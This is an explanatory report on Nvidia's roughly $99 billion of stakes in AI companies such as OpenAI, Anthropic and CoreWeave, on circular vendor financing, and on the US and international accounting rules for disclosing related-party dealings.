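# Nvidia's investments in AI companies and the rules on disclosing related-party financing

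## How public accounts work and what a circular deal is

Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which much of the AI industry runs, and it has lately become one of that industry's larger investors. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia's holdings of shares in other companies reached $99 billion on 26 July 2026, up from $2.2 billion two years before, and that many of those companies buy its chips. US law lets a supplier own part of its customers, but requires it to account for such dealings in a set way and to tell its own shareholders about some of them. Most of the argument over Nvidia's investments is about how much these requirements reveal.

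### Who writes the rules and who signs

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices US securities markets, has the legal power to decide what companies with publicly traded shares must report. It leaves most accounting rules to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body. FASB's numbered rulebook, the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), covers matters such as when a sale counts as revenue, how to value an investment and which dealings a company must explain. The SEC's own rules govern annual reports (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q), including what they must contain beyond the accounts, such as the risks the company faces. A deal can fall under both sets of rules, so a company that has followed FASB's may still have broken the SEC's.

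A company's managers prepare its accounts. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines the annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly "in all material respects". At large companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the internal controls meant to catch errors. A material weakness is a flaw in those controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error going uncaught. The auditor's opinions don't cover whether a deal is wise or a customer is financially sound. Quarterly accounts get a lighter review and no audit opinion, and Nvidia's $99 billion figure comes from a quarterly report, the 10-Q.

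Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. Accountants often start with a rule of thumb of 5% of profit. For a company earning $100 billion a year, that is $5 billion, so a deal worth $1 billion or $2 billion can fall below the threshold. A smaller deal can still be material because of who is involved or what it hides.

### What the statements show

The income statement covers a quarter or a year. It begins with revenue, subtracts costs and ends with profit, which accountants call net income. A company records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, even if the customer has not yet paid. In an ordinary sale, the source of the customer's money does not affect how much revenue the company records.

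The balance sheet shows what the company owns (assets) and what it owes (liabilities) on a single day. The difference is equity, which belongs to the shareholders. Unlike cash, a stake in a private company takes considerable judgement to value, because no market quotes a price for it.

The cash flow statement records cash received and paid in separate sections. Operating activities include receipts from customers and payments to suppliers and staff. Investing activities include buying equipment and other companies' shares. Financing activities include borrowing and issuing or buying back the company's own shares. If a company invests in a customer that then uses the money to buy the company's products, the cash leaves under investing activities and returns under operating activities.

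The statements are followed by notes, which are pages of text and tables. The notes are part of the accounts, and the auditor's opinion covers them. In them a company explains its accounting methods, breaks down totals and describes promises that have not yet become debts, such as guarantees. For a company that finances its customers, the notes matter more than the headline figures.

### Circular deals and vendor financing

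Sellers have long used vendor financing, which is credit, guarantees or capital that a seller provides to help a customer buy from it. A carmaker may lend money to car buyers, for example, and a tractor maker may let a farmer pay after the harvest. A circular deal is an arrangement in which a supplier puts money or credit into a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The two terms overlap heavily and differ mostly in emphasis, since "circular deal" stresses that the supplier's money comes back to it as revenue. A bare guarantee is vendor financing in which the supplier pays out nothing unless something goes wrong.

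The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses "circular financing" for a more elaborate arrangement that combines debt support with share purchases. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account in the Chinese financial press, the Fed's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 described GPU makers that often guarantee the resale value of their chips so that smaller companies can borrow to buy them. The GPU makers and the largest cloud companies also frequently buy shares in these borrowers.

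Suppose a small cloud company with a weak credit rating wants to buy GPUs. A lender will accept the GPUs as collateral but worries about their resale value in three years. The chip designer promises to cover the shortfall if they sell for less than an agreed sum, so the lender makes the loan and the cloud company orders the GPUs. If the designer also holds shares in the cloud company, it is supplier, part-owner and guarantor of the collateral's value. All three roles expose it to the same risk, that too few people will want to rent GPUs. This is why the Fed concluded, in 樊's paraphrase, that these companies' exposure to a downturn may be far greater than the liabilities on their balance sheets.

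*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet begun at seven companies, including Nvidia. The Fed also counted at least $2 trillion of resale-value guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it takes the goods. Such arrangements let a strong company support a weaker one's project "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the stronger company. But the Fed cautions that the totals are undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt. Much of the money may never become a loss, and the total covers far more than circular deals.

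Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They counted a relationship as circular if one AI company invested in another between 2021 and 2025 and either company sold to the other at any point in those years. This includes customers who finance their suppliers. By this measure, 16.1% of investment deals between AI companies were circular, or 46.4% by value, and in 64% of cases the investor was supplying the company it invested in.

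To reach 46.4%, Frost and colleagues count the full size of a funding round even if only one of its investors also trades with the company, so a supplier that puts $1 billion into a $20 billion round adds $20 billion to the circular total. They count the round even if the trade had nothing to do with the investment. The figure is therefore decent evidence that the biggest rounds tend to include a trading partner, but much weaker evidence of how much of the money suppliers put up.

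Frost and colleagues also give a legitimate reason for such deals. A supplier can see how intensively a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, which outside lenders mostly cannot, so the supplier may be the best judge of whether to finance the customer. This seems right, but the supplier's own shareholders are outsiders too. They cannot see the customer's usage, so they have to assess the supplier's decision from the supplier's accounts.

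### A $10 billion example

Suppose a chip supplier has $20 billion in cash and a stock of chips that cost it $2.5 billion to make. It pays $10 billion for new shares in a young cloud company, which gives it a 10% stake. The cloud company spends the $10 billion on the chips. Leave tax aside, and assume for now that the shares were worth what the supplier paid. The supplier's balance sheet moves like this:

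| $ billion | Before | After buying the shares | After selling the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Chips in stock, at cost | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Shares in the cloud company | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total assets | 22.5 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Shareholders' equity | 22.5 | 22.5 | 30 |

The supplier's income statement for the quarter shows $10 billion of revenue, $2.5 billion of costs and $7.5 billion of profit. Its cash flow statement shows $10 billion coming in under operating activities and $10 billion going out under investing activities, so the net change in cash is zero. On its balance sheet, shares recorded at $10 billion have replaced chips recorded at $2.5 billion, and the $7.5 billion difference accounts for all of the profit.

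Someone reading these accounts quickly would think the business was collecting a lot of cash. Analysts often rely on free cash flow, which is usually operating cash flow minus spending on equipment. This measure excludes purchases of shares, so free cash flow is the full $10 billion.

Yet nobody outside the two companies has paid anything. If the supplier had traded the chips directly for the shares, it would own exactly what it owns now. The deal is probably easiest to think of as a swap, in which the supplier gave chips that cost it $2.5 billion for a tenth of a cloud company. The supplier still has $20 billion, so it can make more chips and repeat the arrangement with three more customers. Four rounds produce $40 billion of revenue and $30 billion of profit, and the only cash that leaves for good is the $10 billion that the chips cost to make.

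Real deals are rarely entirely circular. If the supplier had put in $2 billion and the cloud company had raised the other $8 billion from a pension fund, the supplier's own money would have paid for a fifth of the sale.

The cloud company records the chips as equipment worth $10 billion and spreads that cost over the years it expects to use them. If it expects to use them for five years, that is $2 billion a year. Because the supplier records its profit all at once while the customer's costs are spread over years, an industry with many such deals can look very profitable early on.

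If customers want to rent the chips, the cloud company grows. Suppose it then sells new shares to other investors at twice the old price. The supplier's stake is now worth $20 billion, and under US rules the supplier generally counts the $10 billion increase as profit, but not as revenue, even though it has received no cash. More importantly for the supplier, the cloud company can now pay for its next order with money from its own customers, so later sales no longer depend on the supplier's cash.

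Or nobody rents the chips and the cloud company fails. The supplier writes the stake down to nothing and records a $10 billion loss. Adding the original sale and the later change in the stake together gives the lifetime result:

| What becomes of the cloud company | Final value of the stake ($ billion) | Profit on the sale | Gain or loss on the stake | Lifetime result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles in value | 20 | +7.5 | +10 | +17.5 |
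| Keeps its value | 10 | +7.5 | 0 | +7.5 |
| Loses three quarters of its value | 2.5 | +7.5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Fails | 0 | +7.5 | −10 | −2.5 |

In the worst case, the supplier's loss depends on whether it could have sold the chips to someone else. If they would otherwise have gone unsold, it loses only the $2.5 billion they cost to make, as defenders of these deals can fairly point out. If other buyers were ready to pay with their own money, the supplier gave up $10 billion of outside cash, and that is its real loss. The shortage of chips that makes the demand look genuine therefore also makes the financing more expensive than it seems.

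The supplier records the revenue on the top line in one year. It records the loss in a later year, near the bottom of the income statement among gains and losses on investments, and does not go back to reduce the revenue. Suppose shareholders had expected the $7.5 billion of profit to recur every year and had valued the supplier at 20 times its earnings. They would have paid $150 billion for that profit. When the cloud company fails, they lose that value as well as the stake, because the cloud company will place no more orders.

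### Three separate questions

The sale in the example is real in the narrow sense. The cloud company took the chips, owns them and paid for them, which meets most of the accounting requirements. The sale would be a sham if the chips never left the warehouse, or if the buyer could quietly return them. In a broader sense, the sale is real only if the cloud company would have bought the same number of chips at the same price without the supplier's money. The European Central Bank wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". That worry is about the broader sense, and it can be well founded even if every sale is real in the narrow sense.

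**Is the asset worth its stated value?** The balance sheet lists the shares at $10 billion because the supplier paid that much, but the supplier had a reason to overpay. If the shares were really worth $7 billion, the other $3 billion was in effect a discount on the chips, and the true revenue was $7 billion. The question of value comes up again each time the supplier reports. Listed shares have a market price every day. But about half of Nvidia's $99 billion is in private companies, according to Dina, and their prices come from funding rounds in which a supplier may itself be an investor.

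**Readers of the accounts may not be able to tell that the sale and the investment are linked.** Even if a supplier sold real chips and paid a fair price for the shares, its shareholders might not know how much of its growth it was paying for. In June 2026 the BIS complained that companies often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly, as Quartz (2026) reported. In the example, the supplier combines the $10 billion of revenue with its other sales and the stake with its other investments, so only the notes can show the connection. FASB's rules require the notes to show it only in certain conditions. One is that the supplier has significant influence over the customer, meaning that it can affect the customer's policies without controlling it. The rules presume such influence at 20% of the voting shares, and the supplier here has 10%. Unless some other rule covers the relationship, the supplier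 can put $10 billion into a customer, take $10 billion back, and publish accurate accounts that don't let readers connect the two sums.

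## What Nvidia has invested in its customers

Nvidia built most of its portfolio in a single year. In its 10-Q for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported stakes worth $98.9 billion. Dina puts the figure a year earlier at about $7 billion. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so "fiscal 2026" means the year to 25 January 2026, and the steepest rise came in the six months after that date:

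| Stakes held by Nvidia ($ billion) | 25 January 2026 | 26 April 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | 17.7 | 39.1 | 47.7 |
| Private companies | 22.3 | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Companies and funds that finance data centres | – | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Total | 40.0 | 82.4 | 98.9 |

The July balance sheet combines the private companies and the data-centre financiers into one line of $51.2 billion.

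Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares in those six months and sold $7.2 billion. It had bought $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. Net purchases account for $35.2 billion of the $58.9 billion rise, and the rest came from gains in the value of the stakes.

Short-term agreements restrict Nvidia from selling $36.9 billion of its $47.7 billion in listed holdings. One category of these holdings, worth $10.8 billion, includes warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, and preferred stock that Nvidia can convert into ordinary shares.

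Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report (the 10-K). The 10-K's note on *Non-marketable Equity Securities* lists net additions to its private holdings of $17.4 billion, up from $1.3 billion the year before.

Free cash flow excludes all of this, as it did in the $10 billion example. In the six months to July, Nvidia's operations brought in $74.4 billion and it spent $4.4 billion on equipment, so its free cash flow was $70.0 billion. Subtracting its net purchases of shares in other companies leaves $34.8 billion. Nvidia spent more than that, $45.3 billion, on buybacks and dividends, and it borrowed $25 billion in June.

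Nvidia has also promised to invest another $25 billion, subject to conditions. About $18 billion is due by the end of January 2027 and the rest over the following three years. The recipients are AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. In April, Nvidia had reported $27 billion of such promises. Over the next three months it put a net $13.1 billion into private companies, but the outstanding promises fell by $2 billion, so it must have agreed to roughly $11 billion in new deals.

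Some published totals are too high. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) counts $40.6 billion of "marketable securities" that Nvidia bought in fiscal 2026, but Nvidia uses that term for bonds as well as shares. The listed shares it held were worth only $17.7 billion at the end of that year, even after large gains, so most of the $40.6 billion was almost certainly bonds. Fortune (2025), citing the data firm PitchBook, lists Nvidia investments of $6.6 billion in OpenAI and $6 billion in xAI. Those amounts look like the totals of funding rounds in which Nvidia was one of several investors.

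### Customers, suppliers and partners

A good part of the $99 billion is not invested in customers. Dina reports that the largest listed stake at 30 June was in Intel, which was worth $30 billion and had cost Nvidia $5 billion. Intel makes its own processors and is better described as a partner than as a buyer of GPUs. Nvidia's stakes in Coherent, which makes optical components, Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and Nokia, which makes network equipment, were worth between $2 billion and $5 billion each. Since March Nvidia has also committed at least $6.5 billion to firms that make optical parts for data centres. Investing in a supplier can raise other concerns, but the money does not come back to Nvidia as chip sales, as money invested in a cloud company can.

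| Company | Connection with Nvidia | Sum announced | Payment or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Uses Nvidia chips, largely through cloud companies | Up to $100 billion (September 2025), then $30 billion (February 2026) | No more than $18.6 billion paid by 26 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Rents from cloud companies that buy Nvidia chips | Up to $10 billion (November 2025) | Part of a joint $15 billion with Microsoft |
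| SpaceX | Owns xAI, which uses Nvidia chips | – | Worth $21 billion at 30 June 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Buys Nvidia chips and rents them out | $2 billion (January 2026) | Worth $2 billion to $5 billion at 30 June 2026 |
| Nebius | Buys Nvidia chips and rents them out | $2 billion (March 2026) | $2 billion paid |
| Intel | Partner | $5 billion | Worth $30 billion at 30 June 2026 |

At their June values, Nvidia's stakes in Intel, SpaceX and the four smaller listed companies total at least $59 billion. In its July accounts, less than four weeks later, Nvidia reported $47.7 billion for all its listed holdings. Falling prices, sales or both presumably explain the gap. Either way, the total can change by several billion dollars in a month without any new investment by Nvidia.

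### OpenAI

Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the largest of these and the one that changed most between announcement and signing. On 22 September 2025 Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent, a statement of plans that is usually non-binding. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, containing millions of GPUs. The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia planned to put as much as $100 billion into OpenAI, paying a further part each time another gigawatt came into use. OpenAI was to start in the second half of 2026, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation of chips.

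At an even pace, that is $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would have invested the money in stages as its own products were installed, which is largely why the announcement became the standard example of a circular deal.

Nvidia then spent five months playing down its proposed $100 billion investment in OpenAI. In its 10-Q of November 2025, quoted by Newsio, Nvidia warned that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements". On 2 December Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage, Fortune (2025) reported. On 1 February 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider funding rounds one at a time, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Later that month Nvidia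 wrote in its 10-K that it was "finalizing" an agreement and might not complete one.

Huang was right about the legal position, since Nvidia had announced only what it intended to do. But its share price had risen on the September news, so investors had evidently given the plan some weight.

The Nvidia investment that OpenAI announced on 27 February was smaller and more conventional. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank and $30 billion from Nvidia. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Nvidia's $30 billion would buy about 3.6% of the company. OpenAI also announced an expanded collaboration with Nvidia, including 3 gigawatts of capacity for running its models and 2 gigawatts for training them on Vera Rubin systems. It did not tie Nvidia's payments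 to the deployment of those 5 gigawatts, or give the type of share or the payment dates.

Nvidia's accounts partly show when it paid OpenAI the $30 billion. Nvidia put $18.6 billion into all private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter to 26 April 2026, so at least $11.4 billion of the OpenAI money was still unpaid at the end of that quarter. Net additions to its private holdings were $31.0 billion for the six months to July. Nvidia could have finished paying OpenAI by then only if its net investment in all other private companies was almost zero. More likely, part of the $30 billion was still among the $25 billion of promises.

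The new structure makes the deal look less circular, because Nvidia invested alongside others at the same headline valuation. This is some evidence that it did not overpay to give OpenAI a hidden discount on chips, but weaker evidence than it appears. Amazon rents out computing power and signed its own partnership with OpenAI alongside the investment, so $80 billion of the $110 billion came from companies with something to sell to OpenAI.

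### Anthropic

Nvidia has a less direct arrangement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) dates the deal to 18 November 2025. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Anthropic and Nvidia would also work together on engineering future chips and models.

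In this deal Nvidia funds Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia. Only part of the money returns to Nvidia, because Microsoft's charges also cover buildings, electricity and its own margin. Microsoft would also have bought GPUs for other customers without the deal. The $30 billion is twice what the two investors put in, so Anthropic has to find at least half of it elsewhere.

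According to AllMind's *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*, Anthropic's $30 billion funding round included part of the $15 billion. If Nvidia paid its full $10 billion at the $380 billion valuation, it would own less than 3% of Anthropic. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so Nvidia should move the stake from private to listed holdings in its accounts for the year to 31 January 2027.

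Besides selling chips to Microsoft, Nvidia has an interest in keeping Anthropic as a customer. Axios notes that the deal made Claude the only leading model available on all three of the largest clouds. Two of those clouds, Amazon and Google, design their own AI chips, so Anthropic could do much of its work on a competitor's hardware. Nvidia's stake and the shared engineering programme probably help it keep Anthropic's business.

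### xAI and SpaceX

Nvidia invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite internet company, absorbed in February 2026. Nvidia's stake became a stake in SpaceX, whose shares were later listed. In the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia reclassified $12.3 billion of holdings from private to listed, mainly because companies it had invested in began public trading. It did not name them, but SpaceX probably accounts for most of the sum.

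Nvidia's stake in SpaceX had a market value of $21 billion at the end of June, which is a poor guide to how much Nvidia invested. Only the cash Nvidia paid to xAI could have returned to Nvidia as chip orders, because the later rise in SpaceX's price gave xAI no money to spend.

### CoreWeave and Nebius

CoreWeave and Nebius most resemble the cloud company in the $10 billion example. Both are "neoclouds", which buy Nvidia's GPUs and rent out access to them. Dina reports that Nvidia put $2 billion into CoreWeave in January 2026 and $2 billion into Nebius in March. Together, these investments equal only about 3% of the $115.8 billion of revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October 2026.

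Nvidia's investments can still support much larger purchases, because shareholders absorb losses before lenders do, and lenders will usually advance several dollars for each dollar of equity. If a neocloud can borrow $4 for every $1 of new equity, a $2 billion investment supports $10 billion of spending on data centres. Nvidia's money would then account for a fifth of the spending, although without it the customer might have bought far less.

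Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and CoreWeave also overlap. OpenAI named CoreWeave, along with Microsoft and Oracle, as a place where it already runs Nvidia systems. CoreWeave buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI. If OpenAI fell behind on its bills, CoreWeave's shares would probably drop too, and Nvidia would lose on both investments. The two stakes therefore spread Nvidia's risk much less than stakes in unrelated companies would.

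### Which companies Nvidia names

Very little of this detail comes from Nvidia's accounts. In the investment notes of its July 10-Q, Nvidia names none of the companies it has invested in. It reports listed shares, private stakes and infrastructure financiers as totals, and describes the recipients of its promised $25 billion by type. Elsewhere in the filing it names OpenAI, because in August 2026 it agreed to guarantee certain data-centre costs on OpenAI's behalf, up to $105 billion.

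In its 10-K for fiscal 2026, Nvidia named Intel as a source of its investment gains and OpenAI as a deal under negotiation. It also named Anthropic as an investee in its February 2026 results release. The SEC requires large investors to list most of their US-listed holdings every quarter on Form 13F, and outsiders can use these filings to value Nvidia's stakes in Intel, SpaceX and CoreWeave. No such list exists for its $47.9 billion of holdings in private companies.

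Nvidia has also become vaguer about the link between its investments and its sales. In the 10-K it wrote that its private investments "include AI model makers that purchase our products directly or through CSPs" (cloud service providers). Three months later, in the April 10-Q, it wrote that the model makers "may indirectly purchase or use our products in the cloud". In the matching passage of the July 10-Q, it left out the purchases but added the $99 billion and $25 billion totals, which told shareholders more about the size of the portfolio.

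In both the April and July filings, Nvidia estimated that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in the same words in the September 2025 press release. Nvidia therefore most likely means OpenAI, its largest announced investment, but shareholders have to match the phrase across two documents to make the connection.

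### Nvidia's reasons and the critics' reading

Nvidia says in the 10-Q that it invests to enhance its growth opportunities, cultivate its "ecosystem" and strengthen its competitive position. It argues that AI clouds and model makers have plenty of demand for computing but cannot yet borrow on the terms that large, highly rated companies get. On this view, Nvidia is filling a gap in the capital markets. Dina reports that Kress calls the arrangement a flywheel, in which investment helps a customer grow and a larger customer orders more chips.

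Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, calls Nvidia's investments in its customers overreaching. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, summed up investors' doubts to Fortune: "Is this demand real?" Critics and defenders agree on how the financing works but disagree on whether customers would keep buying if Nvidia stopped investing in them.

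Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July. That equaled 24% of its $177.8 billion revenue and about half of the $87.0 billion by which revenue had grown from a year earlier. If all of that money had come straight back as chip orders, Nvidia would have paid for about a quarter of its own sales. The true share is almost certainly a good deal lower, because some of the money went to optical firms and other non-customers, cloud companies have other costs, and model makers may take years to spend what they raise.

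But this check covers only Nvidia's own money. It leaves out what customers could borrow because Nvidia had invested in them, and whatever its guarantees and promises to rent cloud capacity made possible. Nvidia's sales to wealthy buyers don't settle the question either. The largest public clouds and consumer internet companies accounted for $91.8 billion of the half-year's revenue. They can pay with their own money, but some of them bought the chips to rent them to OpenAI and Anthropic.

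The better evidence of real demand comes from people who pay for AI and have no stake in selling chips. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers, which is hard to dismiss as an accounting effect. It announced at the same time that it had raised $110 billion, so its customers were not yet paying for its expansion. The critics have a much stronger case against the pace of chip orders than against the existence of demand.

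A supplier that owns shares in some of its customers has a reason to serve them first, and a rival cloud company waiting for GPUs cannot easily tell whether it has done so. This is a separate concern for competition authorities, and it would remain even if every chip had a paying user. Nvidia disclosed in the July 10-Q that American, British, Chinese, South Korean and EU regulators had sent it broad requests for information, covering how it allocates scarce chips and its investments in companies that develop AI models.

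## Who counts as a related party and what must be disclosed

If OpenAI or CoreWeave counted as a related party of Nvidia under US accounting rules, Nvidia would have to disclose what it sold them, what they owed it and which of their costs it had guaranteed. A related party is a person or company so closely connected to the reporting company that readers cannot assume the two deal with each other independently. Accounting standard ASC 850 lists who counts as a related party. It requires a company to describe its dealings with related parties, but does not forbid them or change how the company records them.

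### Who is on the list

ASC 850 applies to private companies as well as public ones. The simplest related parties are affiliates, which are companies that control the reporting company, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. O'Reilly's *ASC 850 Related Party Disclosures* reproduces the definition of control as the power to direct a company's management and policies "through ownership, by contract, or otherwise". Two companies with the same majority owner are affiliates even if neither holds a share in the other.

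Companies over which the reporting company has significant influence are also related parties. An investor normally accounts for such a stake by the equity method, recording its share of the other company's profit or loss. The other company is still a related party if the investor chooses to record the stake at market value instead, because the definition quoted in Deloitte's *5.3 Related-Party Transactions* covers any stake that would otherwise have required the equity method.

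The list includes shareholders with more than 10% of the reporting company's votes, along with their immediate families. For example, a shareholder with 12% might press the company to buy from another business the shareholder owns.

Directors, executives who set policy, and their immediate families also count as related parties. Immediate family means relatives who might influence the director or executive, or be influenced by them. A company learns of these ties mostly from the people who have them, and Deloitte describes an annual questionnaire for directors and officers as one way to ask. The question about Nvidia's customer Megaspeed concerns this category. Pension trusts that management runs for employees count too.

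ASC 850's definition of related parties ends with a catch-all for any party that can significantly influence the other side's management or operating policies, to the point where one of them might be "prevented from fully pursuing its own separate interests". It also covers an outsider that owns part of one side and can influence the other to that extent. The catch-all sets no percentage threshold and, read literally, doesn't require the influential party to own any shares. This wording causes most of the difficulty in deciding whether Nvidia's customers are related parties.

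### The 20% presumption and the signs of influence

ASC 323, the standard on the equity method, presumes that an investor with 20% or more of a company's voting shares has significant influence over it, and that an investor with less does not. Evidence can overturn either presumption. For example, an investor with 25% may lack significant influence if one family holds the rest and runs the company without regard to the investor's views.

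Below 20%, ASC 323 gives several signs that an investor has influence anyway:

- It has a seat on the board or takes part in setting policy.
- The two companies do a large amount of business with each other.
- They exchange managers.
- The company depends on the investor's technology.

The stake's size relative to other holdings also matters. A 15% stake gives an investor more influence when thousands of small shareholders own the rest, but an investor can still have influence when someone else holds a majority.

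ASC 323 leaves some large stakes outside the equity method. It counts only votes the investor already has, so warrants don't bring an investor closer to 20% until it exercises them. The method also applies only to common stock and to securities that carry much the same risks. Start-ups mostly sell preferred stock, whose holders are paid before common shareholders if the company fails. An investor could own a quarter of a start-up in preferred stock without having to use the equity method, though the catch-all in ASC 850 might still apply.

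The SEC's staff expects investors in limited partnerships, the usual legal form for investment funds, to use the equity method once their stake exceeds roughly 3% to 5%. Nvidia's $3.3 billion of investments in companies and funds that finance data centres could therefore include related parties even if none of its corporate stakes qualifies.

Investors have financial reasons to stay below 20%. Suppose the supplier in the $10 billion example had 25% of the cloud company's votes instead of 10%. Under the equity method, it would defer 25% of the $7.5 billion profit on the chips, or about $1.9 billion, and recognize it over the five years the cloud company uses them. It would also record a quarter of the cloud company's losses, and it could not simply mark its stake up to the price of the next funding round.

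Two of Anthropic's other suppliers have agreed to cap their stakes well under that threshold. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in June 2026 and is capped by contract at 15%, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's cap is 12%. The caps keep the presumption of influence from applying, though accounting may not be the reason for them, since both companies must also consider competition regulators.

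CoreWeave's classification of Magnetar, an investment firm that has financed it since 2021, shows how much judgement the test leaves to companies. In its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) said Magnetar stopped being a related party in March 2025 because it had given up its board seat, held less than 10% of the votes and, in CoreWeave's view, no longer had significant influence.

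Other facts supported keeping Magnetar on the list of related parties. CoreWeave described them in its April 2026 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before an annual meeting, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces. Magnetar had the right to nominate a director until November 2025. In June 2025, CoreWeave hired two former Magnetar executives, one of whom had sat on CoreWeave's board. CoreWeave still owed Magnetar $281 million at the end of March 2026. CoreWeave's founders dominate the voting, so it was probably right to conclude that Magnetar was no longer a related party, but a more cautious company could have kept Magnetar on the list.

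### What the company has to publish

ASC 850 requires a company to disclose its material dealings with related parties in the notes to its accounts. The company must describe the relationship and the transactions, give the dollar amounts for every period in the income statement, and state what each side owes the other on the balance sheet date. It must also disclose the effect of any change in how the parties set their terms. Ordinary pay and expense allowances are exempt, as are dealings between a parent and a subsidiary that cancel out when the group combines its accounts.

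The disclosure requirement covers more than sales. Deloitte's *ASC 850 Related Party Disclosures* lists loans, leases, services and guarantees as common examples of related-party transactions. It also notes that a transaction counts even if the company records nothing for it, so a free guarantee would belong in the note.

In the $10 billion example, a supplier with 25% of the votes would have to disclose that it owned part of the cloud company, had bought $10 billion of its shares and had sold it $10 billion of chips.

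Even a full note may not name the other party. Companies may group similar transactions, and ASC 850 requires the name only where readers need it to understand the relationship. CoreWeave named Magnetar in one note but described another related party in the same note only as an "unconsolidated joint venture".

Companies often say that they dealt with a related party at arm's length, meaning on terms that strangers would have agreed to. ASC 850 allows this claim only if the company can substantiate it. CoreWeave made the claim about its lease from the joint venture, saying it had negotiated the terms with the venture's other investor. That is decent support, because the other investor presumably wanted a high rent while CoreWeave, as the tenant, wanted a low one. Enron gave its shareholders a similar assurance with much less evidence.

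Deloitte explains that Rule 4-08(k) of Regulation S-X, the SEC's rulebook for financial statements, also requires companies that report to the SEC to show related-party amounts in the main statements, not only in the notes. If OpenAI were a related party and bought chips directly from Nvidia, Nvidia might have to add a line such as "including sales to related parties" under its revenue.

### Item 404 and the international standard

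Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the accounts, has its own list of "related persons": a company's directors, executive officers, nominees for director, holders of more than 5% of any class of its voting shares, and their immediate families. The company must describe any transaction above $120,000 in which one of them has a material interest, including the person's name, the nature of the interest and the approximate value.

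Item 404 is stricter than ASC 850 in several ways. Its ownership threshold is 5%, half the accounting standard's 10%, and applies to a single class of shares. The company must also name the related party. The $120,000 threshold for transactions is very low by corporate standards, so CoreWeave's proxy statement lists the $190,000 salary of a co-founder's brother in the same section as a $2 billion share sale to Nvidia.

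But Item 404 covers a company's owners and managers, not the companies it has invested in. CoreWeave must report its dealings with Nvidia because Nvidia owns more than 5% of a class of CoreWeave's shares. Nvidia does not have to report its dealings with CoreWeave under Item 404 unless one of Nvidia's directors, executives or large shareholders has a material interest in them.

The SEC has not changed Item 404 so far in 2026. On 13 November it proposed new rules on executive pay, and its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) includes Item 404 among the rules it would amend. The amendment is probably minor, since the proposal is about pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to prepare their 2027 proxy statements under the existing rules. Nvidia's next proxy statement will be one of these.

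A separate SEC proposal from May 2026 would cut related-party disclosure for smaller companies by dropping their two-year lookback and the rule that can set their threshold below $120,000 (Faegre Drinker, 2026). According to Mondaq, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has also suggested raising the $120,000 threshold for all companies. That would make little difference to circular deals, which run to millions or billions of dollars, but a change to the 5% threshold would matter much more.

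Companies that follow international standards, such as Nokia, apply IAS 24 instead of ASC 850. The two standards cover mostly the same people and companies, and IAS 24's companion standard on equity stakes also presumes significant influence at 20%. But IAS 24 has no separate category for owners of more than 10%, so a shareholder counts as a related party only if it has control, joint control or significant influence. IAS 24 also requires companies to disclose what they pay their senior managers, which ASC 850 does not. Under IAS 24, a customer or supplier does not become a related party merely because the two do so much business that one depends on the other, a point ASC 850 leaves open.

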